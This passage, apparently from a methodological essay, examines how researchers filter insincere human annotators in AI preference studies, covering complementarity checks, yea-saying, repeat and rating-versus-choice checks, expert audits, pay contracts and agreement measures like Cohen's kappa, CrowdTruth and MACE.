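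The restored symmetry, meaning an average sum of 1, is weak evidence because the filtering rule partly produces it. Suppose the averages before filtering were 0.75 for one source and 0.40 for the other, giving an average sum of 1.15. Removing the people with the highest sums must lower that average, whether they were careless, confused or unlucky.

Lowering everyone's answers wouldn't explain the larger effects in both directions. It would move the answers about the shuffled text further below 50, but also move those about the unshuffled text down towards 50. The filter may have removed people who hadn't looked at the images and therefore saw no difference between the sources. Or it may have kept more people with strong preferences, who have less room for error at the ends of the scale. Both explanations fit the published results, and we can't tell from the experiment which is right because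 nobody knew which annotators were insincere.

The larger effects also came from fewer people. At the same spread of answers, going from 60 people to 29 raises the standard error by about 44%. An average of 0.70, which is 0.20 above indifference, would have to rise to about 0.79 to keep the same *t*. The standard error would rise less if the remaining answers were also less scattered.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe the excluded annotators as "less willing to commit to a preference than a dispreference", but their own example shows the opposite. In the example, these annotators are more willing to give the better source a chance above 50% than to give the worse source a chance below 50%, so they are less willing to commit to a dispreference. The same is true of any pair on which someone fails the rule, because if two answers add up to more than 1.1, the higher one must be further above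 0.5 than the lower one is below it.

The experiment also tested how many images annotators need to see. They became more certain as the number of descriptions rose from two to eight, but the increase was smaller from four to eight than from two to four. They were surprisingly certain with only one description. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that people who have seen a single image from each source fail to imagine how much its images vary, and they advise showing at least four.

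In their main analysis, the strength of the preference did not differ significantly between the two directions. They infer that researchers can't manipulate SPA by choosing which system to name first. But they also report that the two directions were symmetrical only after they filtered the annotators. The result of a study without the filter, such as the story study, may therefore depend on which system is named first.

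### Whether honest answers add up

Psychologists have studied this question for decades, mostly with events that either happen or don't. Their findings suggest that most people's answers fit together on average. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge a possibility by comparing the evidence for it with the evidence for its alternative:

*P*(A rather than B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)),

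where *s* is the strength of support that a person sees for each. If an annotator sees 6 units of support for X and 4 for Y, the answers are 0.6 and 0.4. The two answers always add up to 1, because both use the same total. When people divide the possibilities into three or more parts, their separate answers usually add up to more than 1.

Random error can also produce sums that average 1. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) proposes a model in which people estimate a probability by counting examples in memory, and misread each one with a small probability *d*. If the true proportion is *P*, the average estimate is *P* + *d* − 2*dP*. For *P* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.1 this gives 0.74, and for the opposite event it gives 0.26. The noise pulls both averages towards 0.5, but they still add up to 1. Individual sums scatter on both sides of 1, as earlier experiments had found, so about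 as many honest people should give sums below 0.9 as above 1.1, but the published rule excludes only those above 1.1.

Under the same model, the errors have a standard deviation of √(*d*(1 − *d*)/*m*), where *m* is now the number of remembered examples. If someone misreads one example in ten, the standard deviation is 0.10 with nine examples and 0.05 with 36. An annotator who has seen only a few stories or images could easily make errors of this size, at least if people judge systems by counting which one did better.

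Windschitl (2000) reports sums of paired probability estimates in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*. Half of the 440 American psychology students in the study answered in numbers, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In one scenario, they estimated each of two remaining candidates' chances of winning a political award. Another asked which of two professions a person belonged to. The average sums ranged from 0.99 to 1.05, with standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.17. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each answer would give the sum a standard deviation of 0.14, in the middle of that range.

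The students' sums were far from normally distributed, though. About 79% of those who answered in numbers gave probabilities that summed to exactly one. The other fifth must have produced nearly all of the spread, so they typically missed by about a quarter to a third of the scale or more. Most of these students would easily pass the complementarity check, and many of the rest would fail it by a wide margin. Crowdworkers answering eight questions about images may behave differently, but these results are evidence that small independent errors are not the whole explanation for the image study's losses.

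Sincere people's sums can also be too high when both options look strong. Windschitl gave some students a version of the award scenario with two strong candidates and others a version with two weak ones. The average sum was 1.05 in the strong version and 0.99 in the weak one, a small but statistically significant difference. The gap was much larger among students who answered in words, from "impossible" to "certain". People seem to give extra weight to the option named in the question and neglect its rival. An annotator who is asked about X may think mainly of how good X's stories are, then do the same for Y. If both systems write well, the two answers will tend to be too high, and the check will exclude more sincere people than it would if both wrote badly.

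Whether people's probabilities add up to 1 also depends on how they learned about the options. Windschitl describes a 1998 experiment by McKenzie in which participants learned the symptoms of two invented diseases. Those who learned to tell one disease from the other gave probabilities that mostly added up to 1. Among those who learned about each disease separately, the sums tended to exceed 1 when a patient's symptoms fitted both diseases and to fall below 1 when they fitted neither. By analogy, annotators who read two systems' stories side by side should pass the check more often than those who read all of X's stories and then all of Y's.

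Macchi, Osherson and Krantz also reported sums below 1 for two opposite possibilities in *Superadditive Probability Judgment* (1999). A rule that flags only sums above 1 would miss such answers, although they violate complementarity just as much as high sums do.

A respondent's two probabilities may add up to exactly 1 even when their view is unsettled. In Windschitl's second experiment, 372 students read about Sally, who seemed suited to being either a politician or a journalist, and Pat, who seemed suited to being neither a teacher nor a librarian. Half the students bet on either "Sally is a politician" or "Pat is an elementary school teacher", and the other half bet on either Sally being a journalist or Pat being a librarian. Of those who bet first, 70% chose Sally. If certainty in one occupation had reduced certainty in the other, the bets should have split evenly between Sally and Pat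 across the two groups.

Among students who gave probabilities before betting, the figure fell to 57.5%. About 70% of all participants gave probabilities that added up to exactly 100 for both Sally and Pat. Within this group, 64% of those who bet first chose Sally, compared with 50% of those who gave probabilities first. Asking for probabilities first apparently made them weigh both possibilities. In SPA, the second question might therefore improve people's judgments even in a study that excludes no one.

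### The habit of saying yes

Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias or yea-saying. They might answer too high whenever a question asks for the chance that a system is better. Someone whose true answers are 60% and 40% but who adds 10 points to each will type 70% and 50%, which sum to 1.2. The sum exceeds 1 by twice the amount added to each answer, so anyone who adds more than 5 points to each fails the check.

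Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, used true-or-false statements about political news to measure yea-saying, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. They reanalyzed a 2020 survey and repeated it in 2025 with participants from two companies. Each person saw either a statement, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", or its negation. Without yea-saying, the share who agree with a statement should match the share who reject its negation. The share who agreed was higher by about 15 percentage points in the original survey and 12 in the repeat with the same company's participants. The gap was 5 points among participants from the other company, which had a better panel.

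These gaps correspond to average sums of 1.15, 1.12 and 1.05. On the poorer panel, the average answer and its opposite added up to more than the limit that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky set for an individual. Ticking "true" is different from typing a percentage, so the size of the effect may not carry over to SPA. But the comparison suggests that how many people fail the check could depend heavily on where a researcher recruits them.

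Yea-saying and carelessness also overlap. On the lower-quality panel, people who claimed a postgraduate degree showed the most yea-saying. This surprised Cruz and colleagues, because earlier studies had linked yea-saying to less education. The pattern disappeared on the higher-quality panel, and they attribute it to inattentive and fraudulent participants, some of whom probably invented their degrees. The link with education was weaker but still present among people who had passed every attention check.

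Other surveys have found people who agree with nearly everything. Pew Research Center's *Respondents who approve of everything* (2020) describes a group who gave positive answers throughout, even when their answers seemed contradictory. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) analyzed a survey of 11,114 American adults recruited through sources such as advertising and email lists. He found that 7% said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, many of them about rare experiences. In an earlier Pew study, the corresponding figure was 8% for people recruited this way and between 1% and 2% for panels recruited by random sampling.

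Mercer tested a remedy using four trap questions whose true answer was almost certainly no, such as whether the person had visited the International Space Station. About 18% of participants said yes to at least one. Excluding them cut the share of heavy yea-sayers from 7% to 1%, but this was partly inevitable because the traps caught people for saying yes. Mercer also looked at what people wrote when asked what politicians should know about their situation. The share of problematic answers, such as gibberish or replies to some other question, fell from 12% to 7%. That measure did not depend on saying yes, so it is better evidence that the traps had caught poor respondents. The image experiment lacks evidence of this kind, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky could have collected by asking annotators to describe one of the images.

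Researchers don't have to exclude yea-sayers. If someone adds the same amount to both answers, averaging the first with 100 minus the second removes it. For example, answers of 70 and 50 give 60, the true value. Cruz and colleagues favor questions that show both versions of a claim and ask which is more likely to be true. An SPA question could do the same with one scale, running from "certain that Y is better" to "certain that X is better". A yea-sayer would then have no statement to agree with, but the researcher could no longer check the answer against a second one.

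### What a failed check shows

When two stated probabilities don't add up to one, the size of the gap is evidence about the cause. Sincere annotators with errors of 0.10 give a sum above 1.5 only about once in 5,000 pairs, while annotators who type random numbers do so once in eight. The published rule therefore treats a sum of 1.12, which is weak evidence of anything beyond imprecision, the same as a sum of 1.7, which needs another explanation.

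Which kind of person accounts for most failures depends on who is in the study. Suppose that one annotator in five types at random and the rest answer sincerely, with errors of 0.10. Out of 100 annotators who answer about four pairs, the rule would exclude about 17 of the 20 random typists and 53 of the 80 sincere people. The share of random typists among those who remain would fall from 20% to about 9%, but three-quarters of the people excluded would be sincere. With errors of 0.05, the rule would exclude about 22 sincere people, still more than half of those excluded. A filter can thus improve the sample even when most of the people it removes did nothing wrong, so a researcher who refused to pay anyone who failed would mostly be punishing sincere annotators.

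Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's explanation is that annotators understand probability poorly, which is plausible for some of the large failures. Windschitl observed over many studies that a small but notable portion of students use probability scales in ways that bear no resemblance to their normal meaning. Some annotators may also treat the question as a rating, and type 90 for a system they consider very good and 80 for one they consider good. But plenty of misunderstandings pass the check. For example, someone who mixes up the letters might type 20 and 80 instead of 80 and 20, and the total would still be 100.

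Yea-saying fits the image experiment at least as well as a poor grasp of probability does, because the excluded annotators gave high numbers more readily than low ones. But the rule guarantees some such pattern, so the pattern isn't independent support for either explanation. Failure to read is the hardest of the three explanations to infer from the sum, because one of the easiest ways to answer without reading is to type 50 every time, which always passes.

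The difference between an annotator's two answers is better evidence of attention than their sum. An annotator who types 90 for the images from unshuffled text and 60 for the others fails the check because the answers add up to 1.5, but has ranked the two sources in the expected order. Someone who does this in all four comparisons has very probably looked at the images and just types high numbers. Someone who types 75 and 75 gets the same sum but shows no sign of telling the sources apart. In the image experiment, where one source was expected to be better, the researchers could have counted how many of the excluded annotators were of each kind. An ordinary study of taste has no expected order, and an annotator who gives equal answers may like both systems equally.

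## Checking ratings against choices, and answers against repeated answers

The complementarity check needs preference probabilities in both directions. A researcher with other kinds of answers can look for contradictions by comparing a person's ratings with their choices or by asking the same question twice.

A rating-against-choice check tests whether an annotator gives the higher rating to the system they chose. It assumes that both answers describe the same material and that the annotator applies the same standard to both. A repeat check tests whether an annotator answers the same question the same way twice. It assumes that the annotator's opinion hasn't changed in between and that the second answer is a fresh judgment rather than a memory of the first.

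### A higher probability with a lower rating

In the story experiment by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, an annotator's preference probabilities can disagree with the same person's ratings without being inconsistent, because the probabilities are based on five stories by each writer and the ratings on only one. For example, an annotator might give writer C a 70% chance of being better than writer B, but rate C's first story 2 and B's first story 4. These answers are compatible because the better writer can easily have the worse first story.

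Suppose B's story is better in 35% of pairs. (This figure is about single stories, while the annotator's 70% is about which writer is better overall.) If everyone reads carefully, up to 35% of the people who prefer C will rate B's first story higher. The share will be a little lower in practice, because some readers will give both stories the same whole-number rating. If one pair in five ties, regardless of which story is better, the share falls to 28%.

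Someone who picks ratings from 1 to 5 at random will rate B's story higher 40% of the time. A random rater is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely as a careful reader to produce a mismatch, so a mismatch is very weak evidence of carelessness. A rule that allowed no mismatches would pass someone who rated every story 3. If all five comparisons in the study were like this one, and mismatches occurred independently, the rule would exclude about 81% of careful readers and 92% of random raters.

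Ratings of all five stories would make the check more useful. If the differences in quality between paired stories follow a normal curve, B's average over five stories would be higher only about 19% of the time. Some sincere mismatches would remain. For example, a reader might prefer C because B's worst story was terrible.

### Ratings and choices among careful people

People can give conflicting answers to two questions about the same thing. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described what became known as preference reversals. They offered people a bet with a high chance of a modest win and another with a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. The reversals went mainly in this direction, whereas careless mistakes should go in both. A common explanation is that the size of the prize influences people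 more when they set a price than when they choose.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) looked for similar conflicts in judgments of AI responses. They took 500 pairs of responses by Alpaca-7B, a small early language model, and had Mechanical Turk workers either rate each response from 1 to 7 or choose between the two, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then converted the ratings into choices, so that a 5 and a 4 became a preference for the first response. The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs.

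In most mismatches (45% of all pairs), one format gave a tie and the other a preference. The two formats gave opposite preferences in 14.2% of pairs, which is about a third of the pairs where both gave a preference. Ratings and choices agreed in 40.6% of pairs, not much more than the 33% or so expected by chance given how common each result was in the study.

Bansal and colleagues used 13 workers for the ratings and 13 others for the choices, so some of this mismatch must come from differences between people, and it doesn't show that individuals contradicted themselves. In a separate comparison, a fourth worker's choice agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called the pair equal. The researchers also collected ratings of both responses in a pair together. When converted into choices, these ratings disagreed with the ratings of single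 responses in 58% of comparisons, about as often as ratings disagreed with choices.

The workers' explanations suggest that those who rated responses sometimes applied different standards from those who chose between them. In one example, the choosers liked one response for being dense and found the other dull, while the raters marked the dense one down. Pairs where ratings and choices conflicted also tended to be closer in quality.

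Whether people rate responses or choose between them can affect which system seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one scoring model on an AI model's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses. When people chose between the selected responses and a reference system's, the model trained on choices raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. A filter that uses one format to check the other would have to assume that one of these results is the real preference.

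A newer study collected both formats from the same people. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three kinds of painting. Each specialist rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, rested for two days, then compared 612 pairs of the same paintings. (Zhao and colleagues describe the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues as also using the same annotators for both formats, which is a mistake.)

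All five specialists agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, but on only 28.7% when the researchers inferred their choices from their ratings. The specialists used the rating scale very differently from one another, even though they had studied reference paintings for each score. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%.

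A five-point scale also forces ties. With 50 paintings, at least 225 of the 1,225 possible pairs, or 18%, must have equal ratings. In the direct comparisons, experts called ties on between 0% and 25.7% of pairs, depending on the expert. If equal ratings counted as a mismatch with a stated preference, an expert who never called a tie would show a mismatch on at least 18% of possible pairs, however carefully they looked. A fairer check would ignore ties and count only large reversals, such as a 5 for the painting the expert rejected and a 2 for the one they preferred.

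### Asking the same question twice

A repeat check avoids differences between formats. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose it for annotators who choose between two AI responses, and offer a simple model of how it works. An annotator attends to a given pair with probability η (eta) and otherwise flips a coin. Attentive people sometimes change their answers too, so the model includes a second number, δ (delta), which is the chance that an attentive annotator's second answer is no better than a coin flip. Half of those flips match the first answer anyway, so an attentive annotator repeats an answer with probability 1 − δ/2. An inattentive one does so with probability 1/2. Together,

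chance that two answers agree = η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

If δ = 0.1, an annotator who attends to every pair (η = 1) repeats 95% of their answers. One who attends to 80% of pairs (η = 0.8) repeats 86%, with 76 percentage points coming from the pairs they attend to (0.8 × 0.95) and 10 from the rest (0.2 × 0.5).

The table shows how often different annotators would pass a rule that requires at least nine matches on ten repeated pairs.

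| Annotator | Chance that two answers agree | Chance of nine or more matches in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to every pair, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 91% |
| Attends to 80% of pairs, δ = 0.1 | 86% | 58% |
| Attends to half of pairs, δ = 0.1 | 72.5% | 19% |
| Attends to none | 50% | 1% |
| Attends to every pair, δ = 0.28 | 86% | 58% |
| Always prefers the longer response | 100% | 100% |

Ten repeated pairs are enough to catch nearly everyone who answers at random throughout, but too few to distinguish someone who attends to 80% of pairs from someone who attends to all of them. With 100 repeated pairs and a pass mark of 92 matching answers, the researcher would misjudge each of these two workers about one time in twenty.

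Repeating the questions more times can't separate inattention from uncertainty. A fully attentive annotator with δ = 0.28 repeats answers exactly as often as one who attends to 80% of pairs and has δ = 0.1. Estimating η from the agreement rate therefore requires knowing δ, which may differ between people and between tasks.

If the answers are preference probabilities, the researcher has to decide how close two answers must be. Suppose a sincere annotator's answers have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two answers to the same question will fall within 20 points of each other 84% of the time, compared with 36% for someone who types random numbers. The chances of passing a two-sided complementarity check on one pair with a margin of 0.2 are the same, because the errors combine in the same way. But a yea-sayer who adds 10 points to every answer will often fail the complementarity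 check, while a repeat check won't detect the inflation because it raises both answers equally.

### How often careful people repeat themselves

Studies of repeated judgments suggest that δ can be much larger than 0.1. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants chose between the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The remaining 32% may not all be reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same". Participants repeated their preference in 73.9% of the 46 comparisons where they had first called one response much better, and in 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. This difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance.

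The professional art researchers recruited by Zhao and colleagues did better, perhaps because they were experts and saw the second version in the same phase of the study, after at least ten other pairs. Each saw 30 repeated pairs, and their agreement with their earlier choices ranged from 78.3% to 93.3%, so all of them would have failed a strict 95% rule.

When annotators repeat a judgment, their ratings may change only slightly. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports 24 repeated judgments of how similar two AI responses were, on a five-point scale. After a long delay, and with the two responses in reverse order, annotators gave the same rating for overall similarity 16 times. The average change was 0.33 points, or 8 points in total, so the eight ratings that changed must have moved by one point each. By the same calculation, the ratings that changed for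 similarity of form and of meaning also moved by one point each, and annotators repeated 18 and 19 of those ratings exactly. A rule that required identical ratings would count up to a third of these judgments as failures, while one that allowed a one-point difference would count none.

Even a well-chosen tolerance may not divide annotators into two distinct groups. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* uses a collection of judgments called PluriHarms to compare how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they would vary at random. Most people were more consistent than the random baseline, but the scores formed a continuous range rather than separate clusters of good and bad annotators. Any cutoff will therefore separate some people who are almost equally consistent.

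### Steady answers, memory and changes of mind

A person who always gives the same answer passes every repeat check. In *Deja Vu* (Williams, Goh and colleagues, 2017), 402 Mechanical Turk workers counted either flowers in images of dried plants or the Greek letter tau in images of ancient papyri. Each worker saw ten images, two of which were the same or mirror images of each other. Fourteen workers entered 1, the lowest number the website accepted, for every image. Their counts were perfectly consistent, and the researchers removed these workers only because the pattern was obvious.

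When workers choose between two responses, swapping the positions when the pair is repeated catches people who always click on the left, because they choose a different response the second time and so fail every check. But swapping doesn't catch someone who always picks the longer response or who rates every pair "about the same".

Memory can make people look more reliable than they are. At least 90% of the workers in the counting study said they hadn't noticed the repeated image, although only one or six other images came between the two showings. Among those who counted letters and saw the repeated image unflipped, the few who did notice gave two counts that were closer together, which Williams and colleagues interpret as a sign that these workers remembered their first answer. A memorable story would probably be easier to recognize than an image of a papyrus. The researchers also warn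 that a worker who spots the repeat may realize the test is over and hurry through the rest.

A longer delay reduces the effect of memory but gives people more time to change their minds or learn something. In SPA, annotators are supposed to become more certain as they read, so someone who moves from 55 to 75 after five more stories is responding as intended. A researcher who treats that change as a failure would penalize people for paying attention to the new stories.

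Consistent workers also aren't always accurate. Williams and colleagues had expert counts for every image, so accuracy could be measured. Workers who repeated their own counts more closely were more accurate with flowers but not with letters, perhaps because someone who confuses tau with another letter is likely to do it again. Workers whose counts were closer to other workers' counts were more accurate in both tasks, so filtering by agreement would have been better for these factual tasks.

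### Why an expert audit needs so many items

Companies often check annotators by having an expert inspect some of their work. The repeat check doesn't need an expert because it compares an annotator's second answer with their first, so annotators can pass without sharing an expert's taste. However, the company has to pay for extra answers that mostly contain nothing new.

An expert's label reveals little about an annotator's attention when the choice is close. Liu and colleagues calculate how often the two would agree. Let *p* be the chance that an attentive annotator picks the first response and *q* the chance that the expert does. Then

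chance that annotator and expert agree = 1/2 + 2η(*p* − 1/2)(*q* − 1/2).

If *p* and *q* are both 0.9, a fully attentive annotator agrees with the expert 82% of the time and a coin flipper 50% of the time, so the expert can soon tell them apart. If both are 0.6, the figures are 52% and 50%, and the expert would need thousands of labels to notice the difference. Under the repeat check with δ = 0.1, the attentive annotator scores 95% and the coin flipper 50%.

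To find out how hard the task is in practice, Liu and colleagues used estimated preference probabilities for four collections of AI responses. They calculated the lowest error rate that any test of the labels could achieve, even one that used the true probabilities. In three of the collections, most choices were close, and a test needed 100 to 500 inspected labels per annotator to reach a reasonable error rate. In the fourth, most choices were clear, and a test needed far fewer. For an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly audit could mean inspecting several hundred. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that could afford this could have the experts do the labeling instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

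Liu and colleagues conclude that the repeat check has its greatest advantage on ambiguous material, because its accuracy depends on δ and not on *p*. This would be true if δ were the same for easy and hard choices. But *p* can be 0.5 because half the population firmly prefers each response, in which case attentive people will repeat their answers and the check will work well. It can also be 0.5 because everyone is unsure, in which case attentive people will often switch. The lower agreement for slight preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that the second situation matters, so the advantage may be smaller than the model predicts on some of the hardest material.

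### Paying annotators for consistent answers

Liu and colleagues also ask how a company should use the results of these checks to set pay. In their model, the annotator decides how much attention to give and finds attention tiring, and the company sees only the results of *n* checks. A two-level contract pays a base wage and adds a fixed bonus if enough repeated answers match. A linear contract raises pay steadily with the share that match.

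Under both contracts, the company does worse than it would if it could observe attention directly. Annotators in the model dislike risk, and luck affects how many of their answers match, so the company has to offer more to make the uncertain pay acceptable. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* under the linear contract and 1/√(*n* log *n*) under the two-level one, where *n* is the number of checks. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss to about 25% of its previous size under the linear contract and about 44% under the two-level one.

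Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of checks grows, no contract makes the loss shrink at a faster rate than the linear one does. This doesn't guarantee that linear pay is better when a company makes only ten checks. The result also depends on annotators' dislike of risk. If they cared only about their average pay, a suitable linear contract would achieve the ideal with any number of checks.

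A bigger practical problem is that inattentive annotators in the model answer at random. Real people who know that matching answers earn money could do better by following an easy rule such as "pick the longer response". Their answers would match every time, and they would collect the full payment under either contract. Paying for consistency may therefore replace random noise with a shared bias.

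### Predicting one label from a person's others

A researcher can also check consistency without repeating any items, by testing whether a person's answers to different items form a pattern. Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024), in *ARTICLE*, do this with a language model. They give the model ten comments with one annotator's labels, "offensive" or "non-offensive", and have it predict that person's labels for other comments. They score the predictions with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of actual labels that the model found. If the score is below a cutoff, they treat the annotator as inconsistent and remove all of that person's labels.

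Some of the people the method removed look careless. One marked a friendly comment about former students in the arts as offensive and a comment with a racial slur as inoffensive. Another annotator, who was less clearly careless, gave different labels to two comments that both opposed government control of abortion. One of those comments also expressed doubts about abortion and called protests ridiculous, so a sincere reader could find only one of them offensive.

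Dutta and colleagues tested the method on two collections of social media comments labeled by Democrats, Republicans and independents. A cutoff of 0.45 kept about 70% of annotators in the first collection and 55% in the second, and more than 80% of the comments in both. Democrats generally had the highest retention rates, so the filter also changed the political mix of annotators. The model usually predicted each political group's combined labels better after the filtering than before. It also did better than after filtering with CrowdTruth, a method based on agreement between annotators. F1 scores were about 0.03 higher in the first collection and 0.10 to 0.17 higher in the second.

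The improvement is weak evidence that the people removed were careless, because Dutta and colleagues used the same language model, Mistral-7B, to choose the annotators and to predict the groups' labels. If a group contains only people whose labels Mistral can predict well, Mistral should predict that group's labels better, whether the others were careless or just had complicated views. Better evidence would come from something other than the labels, such as whether the people removed had also failed attention checks.

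Different language models agreed fairly well on whom to remove. When each flagged the half of annotators with the lowest scores, 60% to 68% of the people flagged by either of two models were flagged by both. Two random halves would overlap by about 33%. The models' overlap with CrowdTruth was only 16% to 40%, so the language models and CrowdTruth mostly flagged different people.

The cutoff of 0.45 may also let random answers through. Suppose an annotator labels comments by flipping a coin, and the model predicts "offensive" for half of them. About half of those predictions will be right, and the model will find about half of the comments the annotator marked offensive, so the F1 score will be about 0.5. A sincere annotator who is rarely offended could score lower. In the first collection, the same five people labeled each set of 20 comments, so someone who labeled one set would leave only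 ten for the model to predict. If that person found just one of the ten offensive and the model missed it, the F1 score for the offensive label would be 0. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less reliable for people with few labels and can't properly separate justified differences from real inconsistency. Adding simulated coin flippers to the data would be a simple way to measure how many pass.

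## Why insincere annotators are hard to tell from dissenting ones

Every check described so far passes some insincere annotators and rejects some sincere ones. Better checks could make both errors rarer, but there is a general argument that no check based on answers alone can eliminate them. Questions of taste have no answer key, and sincere people answer them differently. An insincere person can give any answer a sincere person can. Two annotators can therefore submit identical answers when only one of them read the stories, and nobody can tell from the answers which one did.

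Totals have the same problem. Suppose 62% of annotators choose story X over story Y. Perhaps everyone is sincere and 62% of people prefer X. Perhaps one annotator in five flips a coin and 65% of the sincere ones prefer X (0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.62). Or perhaps one in five always clicks on X and only 52.5% of the sincere ones prefer it (0.8 × 0.525 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.62). Statisticians would say that these data don't identify the true preference, because we couldn't tell the three cases apart even with unlimited annotators.

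Asking each person more questions helps if the researcher can assume something about how insincere people behave. Someone who flips a coin for 20 questions is equally likely to produce any of 1,048,576 patterns of answers, while sincere people with similar tastes should cluster on fewer. A researcher who knew that all insincere annotators flipped coins could use this difference to estimate how many there were. But the researcher can't learn this from the answers alone, and the estimate will be wrong if insincere annotators behave differently.

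Researchers can't be certain from answers alone whether an annotator is sincere, but the answers can still be evidence. If a researcher randomizes which story in each pair appears on the left, an annotator who chooses by taste has about a one in a million chance of choosing the left-hand story 20 times in a row. How much an odd answer reveals depends on the task, especially on how much sincere people differ.

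### Tasks that are only partly a matter of taste

Many tasks have something like an answer key for some items. Like Nguyen and colleagues, Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labelling tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. In the middle are tasks that guidelines can define well but that still allow reasonable disagreement, such as saying what an unclear image shows.

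Kraus and Kroll would preserve disagreement about subjective questions, but they reject the view that every answer is equally valid. Tired annotators and unclear instructions also produce differences on these questions. Agreement does not prove that the answers are good, either. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television. Their annotators agreed closely, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series, which few viewers would accept.

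Nguyen and colleagues built a model for partly subjective tasks. They used 24,132 ratings from Mechanical Turk workers, who watched short videos of smartphone apps and said how satisfied they would be with the phone's performance on a scale from 1 to 5. People should mostly agree about a phone that runs perfectly or stutters badly, and differ about the phones in between. The model therefore predicts the average and spread of the ratings for each phone, and an unusual rating counts against a worker more when the spread is small. It treats unreliable ratings as scattered around 3, whatever the video shows.

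For example, suppose ratings of a smooth video average 4.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, ratings of a middling video average 3.2 with a standard deviation of 1.1, and unreliable ratings have a standard deviation of 1. Under the model, an unreliable rating is about 84 times as likely as a reliable one to be a 3 for the smooth video, but only about 1.1 times as likely for the middling video. When a question is purely a matter of taste, most items resemble the middling video.

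To find out how people fake ratings, Nguyen and colleagues asked ten workers to pretend to be unreliable and rate videos without watching them. The workers mostly avoided 1 and 5, and chose 2 and 4 slightly more often than 3. A sincere person could easily have given the same ratings. The researchers then added simulated workers with such ratings to their data. One version of their model identified these workers better than a rule based on average distance from other people's ratings, but a second version sometimes did worse than the rule. Neither result shows how well the model would identify real careless workers, who may not behave like people pretending to be careless.

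### How agreement filters work

Agreement filters use other people's answers in place of an answer key. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common methods: Cohen's kappa, CrowdTruth and MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation).

Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

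Suppose two people each label 80 of 100 AI responses safe and 20 unsafe, and they give the same label to 74. If their labels were unrelated, they would agree on about 68% of responses (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is (0.74 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. To filter annotators, a researcher averages each person's kappa with everyone else and removes those with the lowest averages. Someone who labels at random scores about 0. A sincere annotator whose taste is the opposite of the majority's agrees with others less often than she would by chance, so her kappa is negative and the filter removes her before the random labeller.

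Ba, Mancenido and colleagues (2024) warn in *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* that insincere annotators who favor one category can inflate kappa. In an extreme case, two annotators always click on the left-hand response. If both see the responses in the same positions, and each system's responses appear on the left about half the time, they agree perfectly and their kappa is 1.

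CrowdTruth scores each annotator by multiplying their agreement with other individual annotators by their agreement with everyone else's combined answers. It gives less weight to agreement on items that divide people and more weight to agreement with high-scoring annotators. Because the scores depend on one another, the software recalculates them until they stabilize.

CrowdTruth measures agreement on a single item by cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose six of ten annotators call a response safe, three call it unsafe and one is unsure. An eleventh annotator who calls it safe has a similarity of 6/√(6² + 3² + 1²), or 0.88, with their combined answers. Answering "unsafe" gives 0.44, and "unsure" gives 0.15. Someone who picks an answer at random averages 0.49, slightly higher than someone who sincerely finds the response unsafe.

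MACE is a statistical model of how people produce their answers. Each annotator has a competence between 0 and 1. On each item, the annotator gives the true answer with that probability and otherwise draws an answer from a personal habit, such as "safe" 80% of the time and "unsafe" 20%. If this annotator's competence is 0.7 and the true answer is "unsafe", the chance of answering "unsafe" is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. MACE estimates the true answers, the competences and the habits together, and a researcher can then remove the annotators with the lowest competence.

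In MACE, an annotator's habit can be a strong preference for one answer or an even spread over all of them, so the model can represent both repetitive and random annotators. But it attributes every departure from the true answer to the habit, even when the annotator sincerely disagrees. Someone who sincerely disagrees with the estimated truth on 40% of items can therefore have a competence of at most about 0.6. This simplification suits MACE's original purpose of recovering correct labels. A later model, NUTMEG, allows different true answers for different groups of annotators.

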